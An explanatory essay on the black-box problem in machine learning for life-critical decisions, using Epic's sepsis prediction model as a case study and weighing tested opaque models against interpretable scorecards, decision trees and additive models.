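# The black-box problem in AI: opaque models, explainable models and the demands of life-critical decisions

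## What a black box is in a decision process

In engineering, a black box is a device that people know only by its inputs and outputs. The name goes back to radar research in the Second World War. In artificial intelligence, the term usually refers to a model produced by machine learning. A developer supplies many past cases with known outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those outcomes well. The developer chooses the general design and the data but not the numbers, and often can't say what any one of them contributes to a given answer.

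Hospitals use black-box models to spot patients who are getting worse, banks use them to judge loan applications, and courts and benefit offices use them too. A wrong output in these places can lead to someone losing their life, liberty or livelihood, and uses with those stakes are called life-critical. The black-box problem is whether a model that people cannot follow is acceptable for such uses, and what should replace it if it isn't.

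A model is one part of a decision process, which runs from a person's data through a score and a cut-off to the action someone takes, and includes any human who approves that action. Much of the opacity people complain about lies outside the model, in other parts of this process.

### From patient record to treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so many hospitals use software to detect sepsis. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 and a rebuilt version in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still ran the first (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis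 Prediction Model*).

The chain starts with the patient's record, which includes vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders. The record also reflects what the staff already think. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, the order becomes part of the data the software uses. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using the first version of Epic's sepsis model. They measured how well it ranked patients by AUC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted every prediction made before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when they counted only predictions made before the staff had begun to test or treat for it. Jenna Wiens, one of the team, suspected that some of the data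 "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. A nurse who sees a high score cannot tell whether it reflects a colleague's existing suspicion.

The software takes features, which are single items of information such as age or heart rate, from the record. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), the second version uses 66 features, which Epic selected from 900 candidates. Patients almost certainly don't know the full list, though the developer does. A missing feature can matter as much as a recorded one. In the first hour of care, the model gives no reliable score to a patient without a complete blood count, and 30% of the sepsis cases that Wong and colleagues examined at Michigan were in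 this position.

Every 15 minutes the model turns the features into a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. The first version used a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk. Anyone with the list of weights could redo the calculation. The second version uses a long series of gradient-boosted trees. Each tree is a small set of branching questions built to correct the errors of the trees before it, and the model adds their outputs together. Even someone with the full specification would struggle to say why one patient scored 31 and another 24.

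A score triggers an alert only if it reaches a cut-off, which the hospital picks. At Michigan, an operations committee set the cut-off at 6 for the first version, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. For the second version, Wong and colleagues worked out which cut-off would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four health systems. It was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. With those cut-offs, a patient who scored 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan or Oregon but not in Cleveland or Atlanta, though each system had also tuned the model to its own past patients, so a 30 doesn't mean quite the same thing everywhere. Choosing a cut-off means trading missed cases against false alarms. Nobody could find the cut-off by studying the model's trees, and the patient doesn't know what it is or who chose it.

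The alert then prompts a clinician to consider treatment, but the clinician can't see whether that particular alert is a true one. Tuttle and colleagues ran the second version silently on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston and found about six false alerts for every true one, counting each stay once. When they judged the hourly predictions, which is closer to what a clinician experiences, the ratio was 24 to one. Hospitals often let staff mute alerts for some hours. Muting them for eight hours in the analysis lowered the AUC to 0.53, perhaps because an early false alarm silenced a later true one.

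The last link in the chain is the doctor's action, which may be antibiotics, fluids, closer monitoring or nothing. The chart will show what the doctor did, but it will be much harder for anyone, including a grieving family, to find out whether the doctor weighed the alert, simply followed it or dismissed it. The hospital may also not know whether the chain saves lives. The study by Wong and colleagues measured how well the scores ranked patients and was not designed to measure deaths.

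### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell identifies three reasons a person may be unable to follow a decision: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the person's own lack of technical skill, and the scale and character of machine learning itself. The distinction matters because a remedy for one does little for the others.

Epic's first sepsis model is an example of opacity caused by secrecy. Its mathematical form was about as simple as such models get, but it was proprietary, and Michigan researchers who set out to test it independently complained of a lack of public data on its performance, according to ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow opacity". His example is a bank that tells a customer only that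 the system has decided, although the bank could find out the reasons if it wanted to.

Disclosure rules can cure secrecy, and the United States recently adopted one and then dropped it. From January 2025, certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool had to show users 31 facts about it, including who built and paid for it, what data it had learned from, and how well it performed (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). In October 2026 ONC, the federal office that certifies such software, dropped the requirement for these "model cards" (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). The new rule takes effect around the turn of the year, and its stated aims are to reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). The 31 facts described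 the model from outside. They would have helped a hospital judge whether to trust a sepsis alert in general, but a nurse could not have learned from them why a particular alert had gone off.

Lack of skill is a more ordinary obstacle to understanding a model. If Epic had printed the weights of its first model on the admission form, a statistician could have checked a score, but most patients would have needed training or someone to read the weights for them.

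Burrell's remaining source of opacity persists even when a system is fully published and the reader is an expert. Releasing the code and the weights does not open the black box, because the code of a learning system is mostly a recipe for adjusting the weights, and the pattern that decides a given loan is in the weights themselves. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) sets out why they are hard to interpret. The weights interact, so the effect of one depends on the values of many others. Neural networks (models made of layers of simple units with weighted connections) also form internal representations of things like shapes or objects, and these do not map neatly onto single weights. Zednik points out that developers usually have all the weights already and are often the first to ask for an explanation.

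Access to the training process may not help much either. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish between understanding which patterns a neural network uses to predict and understanding how it learned them. On the second, they argue that training behaves like the complex systems natural scientists study. A small change in the starting weights can grow into a large difference later, each adjustment affects the next, and the path depends on the training data. Stein and Raidl think some of the opacity may be irreducible because these properties are fundamental to how networks learn. Their argument is about neural networks, and extending it to boosted trees like Epic's would require separate work.

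Even a full understanding of a model's weights would explain only one step in the decision process. For example, someone who understood every tree in Epic's second model would still not know the cut-off used at the local hospital.

### Opaque to whom, and for what

A model can be opaque to one person and not to another. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing in 2009 about computer simulations in science, defined a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain the output, and adds that which elements are relevant depends on what the person is trying to do.

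His example is a bank's system for estimating loan risk. A teller who types in applications needs to know what kind of information goes in each field and which output to pass on. The back-office employee who approves or refuses the loan relies on that output. An engineer repairing the system needs to know about the variables between input and output, and a regulator's examiner wants to know whether the system complies with privacy and discrimination laws. The applicant is the subject of the decision and may see none of the system. The same model can be clear enough for the teller's purpose and a black box for the applicant's.

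A model is a black box, or opaque, to a given person if they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Later research may make an opaque model understandable. Müller reserves the term "deep opacity" for cases where even an expert analyst could not possibly remove the opacity.

### Readable models, explanations and tests

There are two broad ways to explain a model's output to people. One is to avoid the black box by using a model simple enough that a person can follow the actual calculation behind each output, which researchers call an inherently interpretable model. For example, a lender might start every applicant at 100 points, take off 20 for each missed payment in the past year and 10 for each open credit card, and lend to anyone with 60 or more. An applicant with two missed payments and one card has 50 points, and can see exactly why the lender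 refused the loan.

The other way is to keep the opaque model and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which researchers call a post hoc explanation. A program might raise the applicant's income a little, then lower the debts a little, record how the score changes each time, and report that debt mattered most. Such an explanation may be wrong. A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output. If the model lowered an applicant's score because of their postcode and the explanation attributes the low score to debt, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds plausible to the bank and the applicant.

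People can also judge a model by testing it, without an explanation of how it works. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives scores of 40 and 20 to two patients who later develop sepsis, and 30, 10 and 5 to three who don't. There are six ways to pair a patient who develops sepsis with one who doesn't. The patient who develops sepsis has the higher score in five of these pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

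A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. The version that Tuttle and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.86 when they counted each stay once. Out of 1,000 stays, about 33 involved sepsis, and at a cut-off of 25 the model caught 62% of those, or about 20. It also wrongly flagged 12.4% of the other 967, or about 120. That makes about six false alerts for each true one, because stays without sepsis greatly outnumber stays with it.

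Test results can also go out of date because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was built and tested on and the cases it is used on. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) describes one such shift. In the weeks around each health system's first COVID-19 case, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35% while daily alerts from Epic's first sepsis model rose by 43%. In April 2020, Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right because the remaining patients were sicker. Moving a model to a new place can also cause a shift. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, models transferred well from academic hospitals to community hospitals but not the other way round.

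### Four demands and a dilemma

A life-critical decision process needs proven reliability, a way to catch errors in individual cases, reasons the affected person can use, and someone answerable for its decisions.

Proven reliability means evidence that the process works on people like those it will be used on, preferably from someone other than the seller. Epic's own studies at three sites found an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Results varied so much between hospitals that a hospital can infer little about its own wards from the pooled figure.

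Reliability is an average over many cases, so a decision process also needs a way to catch errors in individual ones. If a laboratory swaps two blood samples, even an excellent model will give both patients the wrong score. Someone has to be able to notice the error by following the calculation, reading a faithful explanation of it, or examining the patient.

Müller argues that someone who asks why their credit application was rejected wants a justification as well as a causal explanation. How much justification people expect depends on the stakes, and he notes that humans are not very good at explaining their own decisions either. Reasons can help people contest a decision or get a better one next time. For example, an applicant who learns that the bank recorded a missed payment that never happened has grounds for getting the decision reversed, and one who learns that fewer credit cards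 would help knows what to change before applying again. Some laws entitle people to reasons, but what counts as a reason is a separate question.

Finally, a person or an institution must be answerable for the outcome, which means defending it and putting it right if it was wrong. In the sepsis chain, a company built the model, a committee set the cut-off, a nurse may have muted the alert and a doctor signed the order or didn't, so each can blame another. When the alerts multiplied in 2020, somebody at Michigan had the authority to switch them off. Wong and colleagues hold that any health system using such software is responsible for being able to do that quickly.

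The dilemma is that each kind of model may fail to meet one of these demands. Tests can establish that an opaque model is reliable without anyone following its calculation. But a test result does not let a nurse check a particular alert or an applicant check a particular refusal, and an after-the-fact explanation helps them only if it is faithful to the model's calculation. A readable model lets people follow the calculation, which its advocates consider essential when the stakes are high. But if it ranks people less accurately, it will miss patients whom the opaque model would have identified.

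Epic's two versions may be an example of that trade. At the same four health systems, the simple regression had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the boosted trees that replaced it had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from giving up the simpler form, because Epic also reworked the model to meet earlier criticisms of its method, and each system tuned the new version to its own patients. The simpler form also did patients little good while the model was proprietary. Even a readable model can run on a mistaken record, be used with a badly chosen cut-off and leave the patient with no one to complain to. A hospital or a bank may then have to choose between a model that has passed its tests but whose individual errors are hard to see, and one whose every step can be inspected but which makes more mistakes and still gives the people it scores no usable way to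 object.

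## The case for opaque models that have been tested

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that a hospital facing that choice should use the model that has passed its tests. His argument was specifically about medicine.

### Medicine without mechanisms

London starts with why people want explanations from experts. If a client asks a structural engineer why a bridge needs a thicker beam, the engineer can point to the load, the span and the strength of the steel. The answer shows the client that the choice isn't arbitrary, and another engineer can check it. A neural network that reads scans gives no such explanation. It has learned associations between images and diagnoses without a theory of disease.

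Engineers can explain why a bridge stands because they know most of the causes that matter, but doctors' knowledge of disease is often much patchier. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. They also adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that no trial has tested, relying on mental associations that colleagues cannot inspect.

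Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because, in theory, removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from coming back. Trials eventually showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped the trial early because cancer and death were more common among those taking the supplements. London concludes that when little is known about causes, careful measurement of how well something works deserves more weight than an account of why it works.

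London concludes that rejecting an accurate model because nobody can understand how it works may harm patients. He writes that, without concrete assurance of some offsetting benefit, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes this sentence in order to answer it.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with sepsis a year. An opaque model would flag 620 of them in time and a readable one 550, so choosing the readable model means missing 70 more patients. This choice leads to more deaths only if doctors would not have spotted those 70 anyway and would have acted on the extra alerts. The argument against readable models also depends on a real gap in accuracy between the two kinds of model, which some computer scientists deny.

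One well-known case seems to count against London's argument. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, and it ranked people with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight on asthma.

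London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual care, which is what its data could show, but was a bad guide to who needs care most. So developers should test a model for the exact decision it will inform, and hospitals should not use it for any other. London adds that readable models carry their own risk, because people who can see the weights may mistake them for causes. This is a good reply, but it makes the choice of test very important, because the network's predictions matched the hospital's records and it would have passed an ordinary accuracy test.

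London's conditions are therefore strict. Regulators would approve a model for named tasks, much as they approve a drug for named conditions. Developers would test it on several sets of data, then run a trial against current care, measuring outcomes that matter to patients. Checks would continue after the model went into use. Epic's first sepsis model would have had difficulty meeting these conditions, because it did much worse in independent studies than in the company's own. A randomised trial such as MASAI, which compared AI-supported breast screening with standard screening in Sweden, comes much closer to meeting them.

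Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out some limits of the comparison with drugs in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. Aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. A model can also become less accurate when conditions change, a problem known as distribution shift. In their example, a model is trained to treat living near a toxic factory as a sign of serious cancer. Five years later the factory has closed, but the model still overpredicts serious cancer, and some patients have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. Such overtreatment is hard to spot in any one patient, and Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials can reveal it.

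The factory example doesn't defeat the argument, because London already asks for trials and repeated checks, but it does suggest that evidence for a model can go out of date sooner than evidence for a drug. Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison is a powerful argument against banning opaque models outright, but add that people can still prefer a readable model when they have the choice.

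### Trust in the process behind a model

A doctor still needs grounds for believing a particular output, even if tests matter more than explanations. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that the reliability of the process that produced the output provides those grounds, a view they call computational reliabilism. In their hypothetical example, a doctor is justified in believing that a program has calculated today's chemotherapy dose correctly because it gets doses right most of the time, even if nobody can trace the calculation.

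The formal version of the view compares two probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy | a reliable process produced them) > P(next results are trustworthy | an unreliable process was right before by luck)

In other words, past success is a better guide to the future when a sound process produced it than when luck did. The inequality doesn't establish how reliable a chemotherapy program has to be, which is what a hospital would most want to know.

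Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can check a program's answers against known solutions and experimental data. They can test whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model's simplifications. The other two signs are the record of past successes and failures and the judgement of experts. Reliability can vary by location. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

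Defenders of tested opaque models also argue against relying on explanations. Suppose one program diagnoses skin cancer and a second produces a heat map showing which parts of the mole led to the diagnosis. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the heat map, and the second program may be just as opaque as the first. This is a serious problem for after-the-fact explanations, but a much weaker objection to readable models, because people can follow their calculations directly.

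Véliz and colleagues noticed that Durán and Jongsma say reliabilism does not require transparency, but in one passage call transparency necessary for establishing reliability. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma maintain that nobody has to examine the algorithm's inner workings. They add that their list of indicators can be extended and that trust comes in degrees. This makes their view more flexible, but it still gives a hospital committee no rule for weighing a model's good test results against a poor record elsewhere.

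Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a reliable output settles what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, for safety. Another waits for the first symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both doctors can accept the prediction, and choosing between their approaches requires judging which risk is worse. The reply to reviewers adds that doctors must at least understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. Doctors are therefore still responsible for catching a swapped blood sample.

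### The double-standard dispute

Doctors and judges are opaque too, since nobody can trace a decision through the brain that made it. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) therefore argue that critics of opaque models apply a double standard. Zerilli and colleagues support some kind of right to an explanation, but they object that people only have to give reasons, usually in a few sentences, while critics want to inspect a machine's internal workings.

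Defenders of tested opaque models cite a good deal of evidence that human reasons are unreliable. A human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a smartly dressed applicant than for a scruffy one. Prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors in similar ways. A judge who has already settled on a fair result may then search the precedents for support. Appeals catch only some of these problems, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's use of discretion or view of which witnesses to believe.

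Zerilli and colleagues think the amount of transparency we demand should depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They would ask a machine for the same sort of reasons as a person, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. For example, an insurer's program could tell drivers that they would have qualified for the cheapest rate if they had driven less at night.

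Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people ask more of machines than of other humans because they wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. If they are right, the reason for this double standard does not justify it.

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, offers a justification that starts with experiments that seem to support the other side. Researchers showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive, then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. In follow-up experiments, though, people who had been through the swap kept choosing the face they had defended. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the changed attitudes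 lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons for them.

Peters concludes that giving a reason tends to commit a person to it. A recruiter who rejects one applicant for lack of experience, then hires another with none, can expect complaints about inconsistency. When one program explains another's output, the explanation has no such effect on the program it describes. If a model uses ethnicity to predict reoffending but the explanation cites age, the explanation will stay unfaithful until a programmer finds the error.

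This shows that the reasons people give can be useful even when they explain past decisions poorly. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and knew of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. The benefit goes mostly to later applicants. A loan officer who rejected someone because of their clothes but blamed their debts may treat the next applicant's debts more consistently, but the first applicant still has a false reason.

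People can also be liable for their mistakes. An employer can dismiss a careless doctor, and a patient can sue one. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist because human motives lead people astray, and that machines have no such motives. That answers the point about incentives, but an injured patient may also want compensation and someone to answer for the error, and the company selling the machine has motives of its own. Durán and Jongsma think the doctor can remain accountable, as doctors already are when they use MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain. The comparison is helpful, but doctors can look at a scan and disagree about what it shows, while a bare risk score gives them much less to discuss.

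Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms could be more transparent than people. Zerilli and colleagues had written that they knew of nobody who had argued this. Engineers can often inspect and change an algorithm's design, which nobody can do with a brain, and this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed as Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. The aircraft's stability software relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, investigators needed to know about the sensor, and saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing would not have helped.

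The Boeing example strongly supports giving investigators access to a system's design. It is a weaker argument against opaque models, because an engineer could describe the Boeing flaw in a sentence, while a flaw spread across a network's weights may be impossible to describe so briefly. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the higher standard as a default that might not apply if it would prevent a breakthrough.

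In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, but says that their hidden processes go wrong in different ways. Human brains evolved slowly and are broadly alike, so people's errors are familiar. AI systems vary in their data, design and goals, and may discriminate in new ways that nobody knows to look for. Hill doesn't measure this difference. If it is real, testers would need to check a model for more than the mistakes that a human expert would make.

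Zerilli and colleagues show that opacity alone can't disqualify a model from work that equally opaque people already do. Their critics show that a machine's reasons can't simply replace a person's, because the social arrangements that make human reasons useful, such as questioning and reputation, don't yet apply to machines.

### From accuracy to benefit

Hatherley and colleagues argue that an accurate model does not necessarily make patients healthier. A diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it well, so a hospital has to judge a model together with the people who use it. They cite a study in which some pathologists wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine themselves. For the second group, understanding why the system had marked an area could matter more than its overall accuracy.

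Clinicians may also ignore a model they don't understand. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. In the research that Hatherley and colleagues review, this aversion is most common among experts in the field concerned, after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when they find it opaque. Doctors using an opaque diagnostic system could easily meet all three conditions.

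Suppose, using invented numbers, that an opaque model correctly flags 80 of 100 sick patients and doctors act on half of the alerts, so 40 patients get treatment. A readable model correctly flags only 70, but doctors act on 80% of its alerts, so 56 get treatment and the less accurate model helps more people. Hatherley and colleagues therefore reverse London's phrase, saying that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice. They add that designers have a reason to build systems clinicians will use, even if clinicians' preference for readable models is a prejudice.

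The objection succeeds against anyone who would choose a model on its AUC alone. It is weaker against London, who also wants trials that measure patient outcomes, because the results would include the effect of alerts that doctors ignored. Hatherley and colleagues do not show that readable models usually do better in such trials. They say that a readable model may do better "under some conditions", and they accept that opaque systems could bring substantial benefits. Opacity could also have the opposite effect, since Véliz and colleagues worry that people trust automated advice too much. If a trial found that patients did better with the opaque model, even after any aversion or overtrust had affected the results, this objection would give a hospital no reason to refuse it.

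In a related approach, *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) treats opacity as a problem when it threatens a model's ability to work on new patients or hinders good joint decisions by clinicians and machines. On that view, a hospital has to look at the particular use to decide whether a model's opacity is a problem.

### Reasons owed to patients

A hospital with good average outcomes may still fail to give a patient something they are owed. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) uses a definition of the clinician-patient relationship that includes explaining the treatment options, obtaining informed consent and respecting the patient's autonomy. These are duties to a particular person, and a hospital can't fulfil them by citing its survival figures.

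An opaque model can make it harder for patients to choose treatment according to their own values. Véliz and colleagues describe a system that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and neither doctor nor patient can find out what that judgement was. Durán and Jongsma reply that the threat to autonomy comes from offering only one treatment. If the system ranks several, the patient can still choose according to their own values. The doctor must be able to explain the risks and side effects of each treatment, but not how the model ranked them.

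That reply works well where the patient has the final say. A woman deciding between two cancer treatments needs to know what each would do to her, and reliable evidence about that may matter more to her than an account of how a program ranked them. Hatherley and colleagues mention citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings, perhaps for a similar reason.

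The case for tested opaque models is weaker when a system decides who gets care at all. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, expect AI systems to control who receives which treatment and for how long, and cite evidence that this has already begun. They say that using black boxes for this raises questions of procedural justice and respect for persons. A patient whose insurer ends their home care has no other option to choose, and the system's good average performance gives them no grounds to contest the decision.

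London's partial answer is to limit each model to tasks it has passed tests for, which makes it harder for an institution to use a model to disguise arbitrary decisions. But the patient's record could still be wrong, and the insurer's rule for who deserves care could be unfair even if the model applies it accurately. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but doesn't extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations. A well-tested opaque model that picks out scans for a radiologist to examine can be good enough without an explanation, since the radiologist can look at the scan and the patient can refuse treatment. If the same model decided on its own who could have a scan, it would need more than a good test record.

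## The case for models simple enough to read

London's argument against readable models depends on their being less accurate, which Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes for many life-critical uses. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least when the data are a table of meaningful features such as age or debt. Part of the evidence comes from Rudin's own work on electrical failures in New York City, where the algorithms' performance on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simpler models and point out problems in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly.

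Rudin proposes a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box when a readable model performs equally well. Anyone selling an opaque model would be accountable if an equally accurate readable one existed. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how well readable models perform on the same task. Both versions are compatible with London's view, because neither stops a hospital from using an opaque model that actually detects more sick patients. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes use that needed a complete black box, but accepted that such uses could exist.

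### How three readable models work

The simplest kind of readable model is a points scorecard. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be back within 30 days of going home, and uses this invented card:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 75 or over | 1 |
| Heart failure | 1 |
| Ten or more regular medicines | 1 |
| Three or more hospital stays in the past year | 2 |

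The hospital adds up the points, s, and converts them into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − 4))

An 80-year-old with heart failure, twelve medicines and one hospital stay has 3 points, which gives a risk of 27%. If a clerk types 11 stays instead of 1, the patient has 5 points and a risk of 73%. A nurse who reads the card can see that two points came from hospital stays, check the number of stays with the patient, subtract the points and get back to 27%. The hospital can print all six possible risks on the card (2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%), so nobody needs a calculator.

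The eleven stays would look just as odd in a list of inputs to an opaque model, but the scorecard also shows the nurse how much the mistake mattered. It helps less with a believable mistake, such as typing 3 stays instead of 2, which only someone who knows the right number would notice.

A short card also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 4% of four-item forms will contain an error. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, has roughly 130 items, so at the same rate 73% of its forms would contain an error.

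Choosing how many points to give each feature is harder than adding them up. One of Rudin's methods allows each feature any whole number of points from −10 to 10, and searches for the combination that minimizes the sum of the prediction error and a penalty for each feature kept. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression tends to give worse results.

A decision tree makes a prediction by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. Rudin gives an example made from Florida data, in which all the branches are on one side, so it reads as a list of rules. It first predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20. If that rule doesn't apply, it predicts arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A 30-year-old with five earlier offences doesn't match the first two rules but matches the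 third, so the tree predicts arrest.

Older tree-building algorithms choose one question at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. An optimised tree comes from a search for the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules or end points

where λ is the price of making the tree bigger. With λ at 0.01, a tree with 7 end points that gets 28% of cases wrong scores 0.35. A tree with 20 end points that gets 26% wrong scores 0.46, so the algorithm prefers the smaller tree. The algorithm behind the Florida rules found the best possible list in under a minute.

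A generalised additive model draws a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

log-odds of the outcome = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + …

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^−total) converts a total in log-odds back to a probability. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a model of deaths from pneumonia whose baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If everything else about an 86-year-old with that fever is average, the total is at least −0.85, and the risk of death is about 30% or higher.

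The curves make this kind of model more flexible than a scorecard. A single weight on age would add the same amount of risk for each year of age, whereas the pneumonia curve is flat until 50 and steep from 66 to 90. Developers can also add terms for pairs of features and display them as heat maps.

Additive models can become too big to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built another one, for hospital readmission, with more than 4,000 terms. For each patient, they list the terms that matter most. One patient's high risk came mainly from 40 earlier admissions, 19 of them in the past year. Such a list is useful to a doctor and describes the real calculation, but nobody could check the whole sum by hand.

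### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin expects accurate simple models to exist because many datasets allow a large number of different models that are almost equally good. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a Kurosawa film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set is all the models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one. If the best model gets 25% of cases wrong and an analyst will accept one percentage point more, the set contains every model of that kind with an error rate of 26% or less.

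*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the effect to noise in the outcomes. Outcomes are noisy when people who look identical in the data end up differently. For example, two people may leave prison with the same age and record, but only one finds a job.

The argument starts with how noise affects a model's errors. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong, and then chance reverses a fifth of all outcomes. The model now gets 26% wrong. The variance of its errors, p(1 − p) for an error rate p, rises from 0.09 to 0.19.

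Higher variance makes a model's results on its training data a worse guide to new cases. Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on the difference, and its main term is

√(2σ² log(N/δ) / n)

Here σ² is the highest variance among the good models, N is the number of good models, n is the number of training cases and δ is the chance that the limit fails. In the example, the extra noise would raise this term by about 46% if nothing else changed.

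An analyst who tests a complicated model on new cases will notice the problem and try a simpler kind. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to four real datasets, and the best decision trees became shallower as the noise increased. They then showed on 19 datasets that a larger share of models are good when the analyst considers only simpler kinds. This happens because the number of bad models grows much faster than the number of good ones as models get more complicated.

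The last step is to show that some good models are simpler still. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every complicated model has a simple one close to it, with nearly the same outputs. If the set of good models is large enough to contain four separate neighbourhoods, each big enough for this assumption to apply, then each contains a simple model, so there are at least four good simple models.

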